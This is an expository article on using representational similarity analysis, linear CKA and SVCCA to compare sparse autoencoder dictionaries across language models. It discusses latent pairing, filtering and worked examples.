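# Representational similarity analysis for comparing sparse autoencoder dictionaries

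## What does it mean for two dictionaries to hold the same features?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two collections of items by measuring the distance between every pair of items within each collection, then correlating the two lists of distances. Researchers have used it to compare brain regions and layers of neural networks. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) applied it to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. SAEs are small networks that break the internal state of a larger network into a long list of components. Researchers hope that these components correspond to concepts the larger network uses. If they do, two SAEs trained on the same language model should produce similar lists, and SAEs trained on different models might too. Testing this requires deciding what makes two lists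 similar, then measuring that similarity.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model processes text, each layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. A common working hypothesis is that an activation is roughly a sum of directions, one for each property of the input that the model represents at that point. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", where the sum might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". These properties are called features, and the network that represents them is called the host model.

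A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents many more properties than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This works as long as few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, with three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the inner products of the activation with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the strengths of all three features exactly, even though the space has only two dimensions. But if all three features are equally active, the directions cancel, and the activation is the same as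 if none were active.

It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because one neuron takes part in many unrelated features. An SAE is an attempt to undo this. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

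The vector $z$ is the code. Each entry $z_j$ belongs to one latent, a learned unit made up of an encoder row and a decoder column $d_j$. The encoder row determines when the latent fires and how strongly, and the decoder column is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Together, the decoder columns form the dictionary. Lan and colleagues worked with Gemma SAEs of 16,384 latents, about seven for every dimension of Gemma-2-2B. In the three-direction example, an SAE with those directions as both encoder rows and decoder columns, and no biases, produces the code (2, 0, 0) and reconstructs the activation exactly.

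Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises codes with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Nothing in this loss refers to the host model's features. A latent may capture a feature, or part of one, or a blend of several, and the blend can even score better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, about 11 of them active at a time, and trained an SAE limited to 5 active latents on average. It reached a squared error of 2.73 with mixed-up latents. An SAE built from the true features, under the same limit, had an error of 4.88. That is why the distinction between "latent" and "feature" is worth keeping.

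### Six ways to make a code sparse

SAE designs differ mainly in the activation rule $\sigma$ and the penalty $S$. The original design uses a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the code's entries. This penalty grows with the size of the active entries as well as their number, so it pushes every active latent below its proper strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) shows the effect with a single latent that should have the value 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss $(1-z)^2 + z$ is lowest at $z = 1/2$. The paper's Gated SAE splits the encoder into a path that decides which latents fire and another that estimates how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the firing path.

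TopK SAEs need no sparsity penalty because they keep only the $k$ largest latent values for each token and set the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes training them on activations from GPT-2 small and GPT-4. A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of active latents, however much information the token carries. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) fixes only the average number per token, by keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens. In the paper's tests, some tokens had one active latent and others had more than 80.

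JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains it with an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents whatever their size. If four latents have the values 3.0, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.2 before the activation rule is applied, a ReLU leaves three of them active, a JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 leaves two, and TopK with $k = 1$ leaves one.

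In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train Matryoshka SAEs, which contain several nested dictionaries. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up these errors. This pushes early latents to capture general properties, while later ones can specialise. For language models, Bussmann et al. combine this nesting with the BatchTopK rule.

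Different SAE designs may not arrive at the same features, even when trained on identical activations, because they solve somewhat different problems. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK rules from a single step of one standard optimisation method, using a different penalty for each. ReLU comes from a penalty on total activity, JumpReLU from a penalty on the number of active latents, and TopK from a hard cap on that number. The choice between designs is also still open in practice; for example, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs side by side, on host models from Pythia-160M to Qwen3-8B.

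### Two senses of "different architectures"

Comparing across architectures can mean comparing different SAE designs on the same host model. A TopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE trained at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B both have decoder directions with 2,304 entries, and those entries correspond to the same axes, so one can compute the angle between a direction from one SAE and a direction from the other.

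The two dictionaries may also come from different host models, in which case the angle between their features is usually undefined. A direction in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries and one in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so they have no inner product. Even when the dimensions match, as in Llama 3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, which both have 4,096, the angle may not show whether features correspond. Lan and colleagues point out that each model learns its own basis, so two sets of features may have the same internal arrangement while pointing in unrelated directions. The SAEs can differ as well as the models. Lan and colleagues compared a Gated SAE with 65,536 latents on Llama 3 to a JumpReLU SAE with half as many on Llama 3.1.

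The latents don't come with matching labels in either sense. Their numbering is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 12 in another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about dictionary columns in general. Swapping latents 12 and 4,000, along with their encoder rows, biases and decoder columns, leaves the sum $\sum_j z_j d_j$ unchanged. The loss is therefore the same for every order, and random initialisation determines each latent's position (and to some extent which latents the SAE learns at all). Matryoshka SAEs are a partial exception, since their low-numbered latents belong to the smaller dictionaries. With fixed nesting sizes, though, the order within each block is still arbitrary.

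### Splitting and absorption

Two dictionaries can divide the same material differently, so better labels would not be enough to tell whether they hold the same features. A small SAE may have one latent for punctuation marks. A larger one may have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. This is called splitting, and it can happen even when each of the narrow latents is perfectly interpretable.

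In absorption, a general latent stops firing on a specific case that has its own latent. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one of them fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Sue" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent still fired on female words in general but not on "Lily", which now had its own latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) coined the term and traced the cause to the sparsity penalty. Suppose the "female" feature occurs without "Lily" with probability $p$ and together with it with probability $q$, always at strength 1. A dictionary with a separate direction for each feature incurs an average L1 penalty of $p + 2q$, because two latents fire on every "Lily". The SAE can instead add the "female" direction to the "Lily" latent's decoder direction,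 so that the general latent doesn't need to fire on "Lily". The reconstruction is just as exact, and the penalty falls to $p + q$ (or about $p + 1.4q$ if the decoder directions must have length one).

### Four meanings of "the same feature"

Whether the clean dictionary and the absorbing one hold the same features depends on what one compares. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures for a pair of latents $j$ and $k$ from two SAEs at the same location in a host model.

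Two latents can have the same direction. The cosine of the angle between $d_j$ and $d_k$ measures how closely their directions match, and it equals their inner product when both vectors have length one.

Or they can have the same firing pattern, which one measures over a body of text:

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}.$$

The value is 1 if the two activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire on the same token.

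Features $j$ and $k$ can also have the same effect on the output. We can test this by removing feature $j$'s contribution, $z_j d_j$, from the activation, running the rest of the host model, and recording how its scores for the next token change. We then do the same for $k$ and compare the two sets of changes across many inputs.

These measures can disagree, as they do in the "Lily" case. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions and "Lily" accounts for a quarter of all female words. The general latents of the two dictionaries then have identical directions, with a cosine of 1, but a firing similarity of only 0.87, because one of them is silent on "Lily". The two "Lily" latents fire on exactly the same tokens, but their cosine is 0.71, because one direction has "female" mixed into it. Removing that latent, unlike removing the other, would also remove the information that Lily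 is female, so their effects on the output can differ as well. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, two latents can share a direction and never fire together, or always fire together and have perpendicular directions.

Splitting a general latent into narrower ones predictably lowers firing similarity. In an idealised model, a narrow latent that takes over a quarter of the general latent's squared activation has a firing similarity of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ with it. Four such latents could replace the general one completely, even though each has a similarity of only 0.5 with it.

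Two dictionaries can also be compared by where each latent sits relative to the others. Earlier work found latents for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B. These models share no common axes for comparing their "March" directions, but one can check whether March lies between February and April in each circle. Lan and colleagues call latents with similar firing patterns "correlated", and reserve "analogous" for correlated latents whose surrounding spaces also have a similar layout.

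RSA addresses this fourth meaning. When the items are decoder directions, it uses only the distances within each dictionary, so it needs no shared axes and works across host models. For the same reason, it cannot detect whether the directions themselves match. Rotating every direction in a two-dimensional dictionary by 90 degrees makes each one perpendicular to its original but leaves all the distances, and therefore the RSA result, unchanged. RSA does detect some of the effects of absorption. In the "Lily" case, the distance between the general and the specific direction shrinks from 1.41 to 0.77. The calculation does not use firing patterns or effects on the output.

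Before comparing the February–March distance in one dictionary with its counterpart in another, researchers must decide which latents represent February and March in each. Lan and colleagues matched latents by correlating their activations on shared text, so their RSA scores describe the layout of latents already selected for firing similarly. RSA also gives a single score for the whole set of matched pairs, which can be high even if some of the pairs are wrong.

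## How does representational similarity analysis work on a dictionary?

RSA comes from neuroscience. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to test computational models of the brain against recordings of its activity. An fMRI scan measures activity in thousands of small volumes called voxels, and nobody knows which voxel, if any, corresponds to which unit of a model. The same problem comes up when comparing two people's brains, or a person's with a monkey's. But experimenters do know which picture a person was looking at during each measurement, so they can compare responses to different pictures instead of matching voxels. If a brain region responds similarly to two faces and differently to a house, an accurate model of that region should do the same.

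Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call this the "representational dissimilarity trick". Matching voxels to model units directly usually requires a separate set of experimental data to work out the mapping, and comparing distances avoids that step. With an SAE, the items can be latents instead of pictures. Nobody knows in advance which latents in the two dictionaries correspond, so researchers again have to work out a mapping.

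### From distances to a score

Suppose there are $n$ items, and item $i$ has a vector $x_i$ in the first space and $y_i$ in the second. The two vectors needn't have the same number of entries. The first step is to measure the distance between every two items in the first space and enter it in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM):

$$D^X_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2.$$

The second space gets its own table, $D^Y$, with the items in the same order. Each table is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so the $n(n-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal contain everything there is to know. Reading those entries off in the same order gives two lists of equal length, and the RSA score is their correlation:

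$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \operatorname{corr}\big(\text{upper}(D^X),\ \text{upper}(D^Y)\big).$$

The diagonal stays out because its zeros agree in every comparison and would raise the score for no reason.

Researchers choose different distances and correlations. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists the Euclidean distance, the correlation distance (one minus the Pearson correlation of the two vectors) and the Mahalanobis distance, which first rescales the space to even out the noise. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues, 2019) compares language models with brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, using cosine similarity within each space and Pearson correlation between the spaces. For SAE dictionaries, Lan and colleagues used Euclidean distance and Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance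 with its rank.

Nili and colleagues also recommend ranks, because we seldom have good reason to expect the distances in one system to be a linear function of those in another. Ranks also make some of the other choices irrelevant. If all decoder directions have length one, the squared Euclidean distance between two of them is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so ordering pairs from closest to farthest is the same as ordering them from highest to lowest cosine. Euclidean, squared Euclidean and cosine distance therefore all give the same Spearman score, though generally not the same Pearson correlation.

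### Inputs or latents as items

The items can be the tokens of a text. Both SAEs process the same $n$ tokens, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the codes they produce for token $i$. The latents don't need to be paired, because the codes are already paired by token, just as responses were paired by picture in neuroscience. The dictionaries can differ in size and come from different host models, as long as both models split the text into the same tokens. The order of the latents doesn't matter either, since reordering the entries of every code in the same way doesn't change the distances.

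Distances between codes depend on how finely a dictionary splits its latents. A comma and a full stop can have the same code in dictionary A, which has one latent for punctuation, while in dictionary B, which has a latent for each, their codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the Euclidean distance between them rises from 0 to 1.41. Sparsity also produces ties. If an SAE keeps 32 of 32,768 latents per token, and all latents fired equally often and independently, only about 3% of token pairs would share an active latent, and all other pairs would have a cosine distance of exactly 1. Real latents fire very unevenly, so more pairs overlap, but many ties are still likely. When one of the models predicts ties, Nili and colleagues recommend replacing Spearman's correlation with Kendall's $\tau_A$, which is based on how many pairs of distances the two lists put in the same order.

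A high score in code space is still weak evidence that individual latents match. Rotating all of B's codes would blend each latent with the others without changing B's RDM. Two dictionaries could therefore score 1 even if no latent in one has a counterpart in the other, although requiring codes to be sparse and non-negative rules out most such rotations in practice.

One can also keep the tokens as items and measure the distances between their reconstructions. For two tokens with codes $z_i$ and $z_j$, the two squared distances are

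$$\underbrace{(z_i - z_j)^\top (z_i - z_j)}_{\text{between codes}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{(z_i - z_j)^\top\, W_{\text{dec}}^\top W_{\text{dec}}\,(z_i - z_j)}_{\text{between reconstructions}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^\top W_{\text{dec}}$ contains the inner products between decoder directions, so reconstruction distances account for latents that point in similar directions. If B's comma and full-stop latents have unit-length decoder directions with a cosine of 0.8, the reconstructions of a comma and a full stop are only 0.63 apart, and splitting has less effect on the score.

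But reconstruction distances are a poor test of whether two dictionaries hold the same features. Two SAEs on the same host model are trained to reproduce the same activations, so if both do it well, their RDMs are nearly identical whatever latents they use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with mixed-up latents, and it had a lower reconstruction error than the true features did. RSA on reconstructions would hardly detect the mixing. With two host models, the result is close to comparing the models' activations directly, with some error added by the SAEs.

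In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on pretrained vision models and compared the models using both raw activations and SAE latents. The models looked more alike when compared by their latents. They attribute this to superposition. Two models can hold the same features but pack them into their dimensions differently, and distances between activations depend on the packing.

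The items can also be the latents themselves, each represented by its decoder direction, as in Lan and colleagues' work. They point out that earlier work compared representations of inputs, so the data already determined which items to pair. In their version, each dictionary is a matrix with a row for each latent and a column for each of the host model's dimensions. The columns can be in any order, but the rows of the two matrices must match one to one, so any latent without a partner must be removed.

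Once the latents are paired, RSA on decoder directions uses no text, so its score depends only on the dictionary, while the scores for codes and reconstructions also depend on which tokens the researcher chose. The calculation can be large because a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million distances between latents. After Lan and colleagues removed the latents without a good partner, typically a fifth of the matched pairs remained, which reduces the number of distances to about five million.

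### A worked example with three latents

Suppose two dictionaries each have a latent for "Monday", one for "Tuesday" and one for "rage". The distances between their decoder directions are:

| Pair | Dictionary A | Rank | Dictionary B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday–Tuesday | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Monday–rage | 1.2 | 2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Tuesday–rage | 1.3 | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |

Both dictionaries put the two weekdays close together and "rage" far from either. They disagree about which weekday is nearer to "rage". When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation for a list of $m$ distances is

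$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of distance $i$. Here the differences are 0, −1 and 1, so $r_s = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$.

Now suppose the pairing is wrong, so that A's "Tuesday" is paired with B's "rage" and A's "rage" with B's "Tuesday". The dictionaries themselves haven't changed, but the list for B now starts with the distance between "Monday" and "rage" and becomes 1.4, 0.6, 1.1. Its ranks are 3, 1 and 2, the differences from A's ranks are −2, 1 and 1, and the score falls to $1 - 36/24 = -0.5$.

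A different mistake raises the score. If A's "Monday" is paired with B's "Tuesday" and A's "Tuesday" with B's "Monday", the list for B becomes 0.6, 1.1, 1.4. Its ranks now match A's exactly, so this wrong pairing scores 1, the highest of all six possible pairings. The two weekday latents are so close together that swapping them changes the distances only a little, and here that change happens to cancel the one disagreement between the dictionaries. With thousands of latents, such a coincidence is very unlikely for the pairing as a whole, but swapping near neighbours can still have little effect on the score.

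### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products where RSA compares distances. Put the vectors of the $n$ items in the rows of a matrix $X$ for the first space and $Y$ for the second, and subtract from each column its mean. Then $XX^\top$ is the table of inner products between items in the first space, and linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

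$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The bracket is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed this measure for comparing neural network layers. Statisticians have called the same quantity the RV coefficient since the 1970s.

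When the rows are codes, each entry of $Y^\top X$ in the second form of the formula measures how strongly one latent of A and one latent of B vary together, and the numerator sums the squares of these entries. CKA on codes therefore needs no pairing, because it counts every possible pair of latents. In the earlier example of splitting, four narrower latents replace a general one, each with a quarter of its squared activation. If no two of the four ever fire together, and centring is left out to keep the sums simple, the numerator is $4 \times (1/4)^2 = 1/4$ and the denominator is $1 \times 1/2$, so the score is 0.5.

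CKA and RSA are closer relatives than their formulas suggest. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, starts from the identity

$$\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = x_i^\top x_i + x_j^\top x_j - 2\,x_i^\top x_j.$$

Centring a table means shifting its rows and columns so that each sums to zero. This removes the first two terms, since each depends on only one of the two items. The centred table of squared distances is therefore −2 times the centred table of inner products, and the factor cancels in the cosine. So RSA is exactly linear CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances, centres both tables and compares them by their cosine.

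Without centring, the cosine similarity between the squared distances can differ a lot from linear CKA. Suppose "Monday" and "Tuesday" coincide in one dictionary, with "rage" at distance 1 from both. In the other dictionary, "rage" lies halfway between them, at distance 1 from each. With the Monday-Tuesday pair listed first, the squared distances are (0, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 1). Their cosine is 1/3, while linear CKA is 0. Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives an uncentred score below 1/3.

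His proof doesn't cover Spearman's correlation, which he sets aside as hard to analyse, so it doesn't apply to the scores that Lan and colleagues report. In the weekday example, the correct pairing gives a Spearman's correlation of 0.5 but a linear CKA of 0.92. CKA is so high because the large differences are similar in both dictionaries (both weekdays are far from "rage"), and the ranks differ because of fairly small ones.

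RSA can also use inner products. Liu and colleagues define this version as the Pearson correlation between the entries above the diagonal of the two inner-product tables. They show that it and linear CKA approach the same value as the number of inputs grows, if the underlying features are uncorrelated and equally variable. Decoder directions aren't guaranteed to meet these conditions, and the diagonal can affect their score. Linear CKA includes each item's inner product with itself, which is about the same for every item when all the vectors have length one. This raises the score even when the pairing is meaningless. Over all six pairings of the weekday example, linear CKA averages 0.62, and Spearman's correlation averages 0.

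### SVCCA

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures whether the main directions of variation in one space are linear combinations of those in the other. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to compare the layers of neural networks.

The first step is a singular value decomposition of the centred matrix, $X = U_X S_X V_X^\top$. The columns of $U_X$ are patterns across the $n$ items, ordered by how much variance they explain. Raghu and colleagues keep enough columns to cover 99% of the variance and discard the rest as mostly noise. We write $\tilde U_X$ and $\tilde U_Y$ for the columns kept from each decomposition, and $k_X$ and $k_Y$ for how many there are.

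The second step is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It looks for the combination of columns of $\tilde U_X$ and the combination of columns of $\tilde U_Y$ that correlate most strongly, then for the next-best combinations that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The resulting correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$ are the singular values of $\tilde U_X^\top \tilde U_Y$, and the score is their mean:

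$$\text{SVCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{\min(k_X, k_Y)}\sum_i \rho_i.$$

All three measures stay the same if one rotates or reflects a dictionary, or multiplies all its directions by the same positive number. An invertible linear map that stretches some directions more than others can change RSA and linear CKA. It doesn't change SVCCA as long as the first step keeps the same subspace, because the columns of $\tilde U_X$ have the same length whatever the original spread was.

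Four items are enough to show this if they lie at the corners of a square in one space and, in the same order, at the corners of a rectangle three times as wide as it is high in the other. The table gives the scores for this example and the weekday example.

| Comparison | RSA (Spearman) | Linear CKA | SVCCA (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square and 3:1 rectangle | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Weekday example, correct pairing | 0.5 | 0.92 | 1 |
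| "Tuesday" and "rage" swapped | −0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| "Monday" and "Tuesday" swapped | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |

SVCCA gives 1 for the weekday example under every pairing, even though the pairings contradict one another. Three centred items can vary in only two independent ways, and both dictionaries contain both, so a perfect linear match always exists. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any measure unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as items. Dictionaries have thousands of dimensions, so SVCCA is informative only if there are many more latents than dimensions, or if its first step discards most of the directions.

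### Why SVCCA and RSA can disagree

Lan and colleagues compared SAEs at layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, and the same paired latents scored 0.70 on SVCCA and 0.195 on RSA. They interpret the lower RSA scores as a sign that the pairwise differences between latents are less similar. Differences in how the two measures weight evidence can produce a gap this large, and more data wouldn't necessarily close it.

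Kornblith and colleagues show the weighting by writing CCA and CKA in terms of the same quantities. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the columns of $U_X$ and $U_Y$, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the variation that each accounts for (the squared singular values). With $p$ the smaller number of dimensions, the mean squared canonical correlation and linear CKA are

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

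CCA weights every direction equally, and CKA weights each in proportion to its variation. SVCCA is a compromise that weights the directions kept in its first step equally and ignores the rest. RSA with Spearman's correlation ranks pairs of items by distance instead of weighting directions in this way. Each pair takes one place in the ranking, however unusual its distance.

Most distances in a dictionary are similar to those between random directions. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and about 95% of the distances between such directions lie between 1.38 and 1.44. It may be chance that one such pair is slightly farther apart than another, but these comparisons make up most of the ranking.

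Suppose two dictionaries each have 1,000 latents and agree perfectly on how to divide them into 100 topics of ten. Latents on the same topic are closer to each other than to any other latent, and the order of the distances is otherwise random. Only 4,500 of the 499,500 pairs share a topic, a fraction $p$ of about 0.009, so the expected Spearman correlation is $3p(1-p)$, or about 0.03. If latents on the same topic have a cosine of about 0.5, the 99 strongest directions in each dictionary are approximately the ones that separate the topics, and SVCCA gives a score above 0.9 when it keeps only those directions. Both scores are correct, because the dictionaries share their broad layout but almost none of their finer structure.

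The scores that Lan and colleagues got from random pairings suggest that something similar happened in the Gemma comparison. When $n$ latents are paired at random, the squared correlation between one direction from each dictionary averages $1/(n-1)$. If SVCCA keeps $k$ directions from each, its average score for random pairings must be at least $k/(n-1)$. Lan and colleagues report an average of 0.009 over ten random pairings. Filtering typically left them with a fifth of the latents, or about 3,300 here, so $k$ can't have been much above 30. The score of 0.70 would then describe at most a few dozen of the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions, while the RSA score of 0.195 covers all of them.

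It would be a mistake to choose the measure that gives the higher score or to treat either one as the standard. Kornblith and colleagues tested several measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time and SVCCA 9.9%. On Transformers, the networks behind current language models, all the measures did reasonably well, and one form of CCA was slightly better than linear CKA. These tests compared activations on shared inputs, and the correct match for each item was known.

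## How are features paired, and what must a score be compared with?

Lan and colleagues pair latents by their firing patterns to put the rows of two dictionaries in matching order. They then discard most of the pairs and compute their scores on the rest. All these steps affect the scores, so a score of 0.2 or 0.7 means little without knowing what unrelated or nearly identical dictionaries would score under the same procedure.

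### From shared text to pairs

The two host models first read the same text. For the Pythia models, a family of small open models, Lan and colleagues used 100 passages of up to 300 tokens from a collection of web pages, or 30,000 tokens in all. For the Gemma models they used 22,500 tokens. Each latent then has a list of values, one per token. If $a_{jt}$ is the value of latent $j$ in the first SAE on token $t$, and $b_{kt}$ is the value of latent $k$ in the second, their correlation is

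$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_t (a_{jt}-\bar a_j)(b_{kt}-\bar b_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_{jt}-\bar a_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_{kt}-\bar b_k)^2}}.$$

There are 268 million such correlations between two SAEs with 16,384 latents each. Each latent in the smaller model's SAE is paired with the latent in the other SAE that it correlates with most. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) also paired latents by activation correlation before computing SVCCA and RSA on two Gemma-2 models.

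Suppose the text is "See you Monday or Tuesday then", with one token per word. Dictionary A has a weekday latent with the value 4 on "Monday" and 2 on "Tuesday". Dictionary B has a "Monday" latent with the value 3 on "Monday" and a "Tuesday" latent with the value 5 on "Tuesday". The weekday latent correlates at 0.88 with B's "Monday" latent and at 0.29 with its "Tuesday" latent. If each latent in A is matched to its most correlated latent in B, the weekday latent is paired with the "Monday" latent, and the "Tuesday" latent has no partner. If each latent in B is matched to its most correlated latent in A, both are paired with the weekday latent. The procedure is therefore not symmetric, though Lan and colleagues found similar results when they matched each of the larger model's latents to one in the smaller model.

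The sum over $t$ requires token $t$ to be the same piece of text in both models. If one model reads "unhappiness" as a single token and the other splits it into three, the values at the same position in their lists no longer correspond to the same text. Lan and colleagues therefore compared Pythia models with each other, Gemma with Gemma and Llama with Llama. They also tried pairing latents by meaning alone, which worked for some examples but not consistently. Their scores don't show whether a Gemma model and a Llama model share features.

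The amount of text matters too, because latents fire rarely. The public Pythia SAEs activate 16 of their 32,768 latents per token, so over 30,000 tokens a latent fires about 15 times on average, and many must fire less often. If a latent in each SAE fires only once, and on the same token, the two correlate perfectly whatever they represent. Lan and colleagues repeated the Pythia comparison with 90,000 tokens, and in another test they used text from a different collection. The scores changed little, except at one outlying layer. This suggests the overall pattern doesn't depend on the sample, although many individual pairs might.

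### What the filters remove

Every latent has a best match in the other dictionary, even if nothing there resembles it. Lan and colleagues drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1, then apply three more filters.

One filter removes latents that respond to punctuation or padding. It drops a latent's pair if any of the latent's five strongest examples is a full stop, comma, exclamation mark, question mark, hyphen, space, line break or padding token. Lan and colleagues introduced this filter after noticing that such pairs lowered the scores. They suspect that the pairs are often wrong, because a model can gather information about a whole phrase at the punctuation mark that follows it. Two latents might both peak on exclamation marks but represent different things, with one firing in "I am BOB!" because of the name and the other in "that cat ate!" because of the eating.

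They tested this filter on two SAEs trained from different random seeds on a one-layer language model, which was itself trained on children's stories (TinyStories). Removing the latents for full stops and padding raised the SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing the latents for seven randomly chosen other tokens left it at 0.73. So the gain comes from removing these particular latents, not from having fewer latents. But the test can't show whether these latents were paired with the wrong partners or whether the two dictionaries really do arrange them differently. If the dictionaries do arrange them differently, the filter removes evidence of disagreement.

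Another filter requires the two latents in a pair to share at least one of their five strongest tokens. This removes accidental pairs, but it also favours latents tied to particular words. Two latents for sarcasm could respond to the same passages but activate most strongly on different words.

The last filter removes pairs in which several latents have the same partner. If these pairs were kept, several distinct directions from one dictionary would be paired with copies of a single direction from the other, and the distance between those copies would be zero. For layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, removing these pairs raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. Most other scores rose slightly, and a few fell. In the weekday example, which is a case of splitting, the filter would keep at most one of B's two latents. It therefore removes much of the evidence that two dictionaries divide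 the same material differently. Lan and colleagues did not evaluate splitting or absorption separately.

The number of surviving pairs varies a lot between layers:

| Comparison | Latents per SAE | Pairs left after token filters | Pairs left after removing shared partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m layer 1, Pythia-160m layer 1 | 32,768 | 23,600 (72%) | 7,553 (23%) |
| Pythia-70m layer 3, Pythia-160m layer 5 | 32,768 | 8,170 (25%) | 4,796 (15%) |
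| Pythia-70m layer 5, Pythia-160m layer 3 | 32,768 | 6,625 (20%) | 1,880 (6%) |
| Gemma-1-2B layer 12, Gemma-2-2B layer 14 | 16,384 | 4,214 (26%) | 3,553 (22%) |

In the first comparison, most of the discarded pairs involve latents that share a partner. In the Gemma comparison, the token filters remove nearly all of the discarded pairs. Lan and colleagues say that 10 to 30% of pairs usually survive.

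### The score covers only the surviving pairs

Suppose two dictionaries have a fifth of their latents in common and the rest are unrelated. If the filters work perfectly, they keep only the shared fifth, and RSA gives a score of 1, the same as for two identical dictionaries. Distances between the shared latents make up only 4% of the distances in each dictionary, and the score contains no information about the other 96%.

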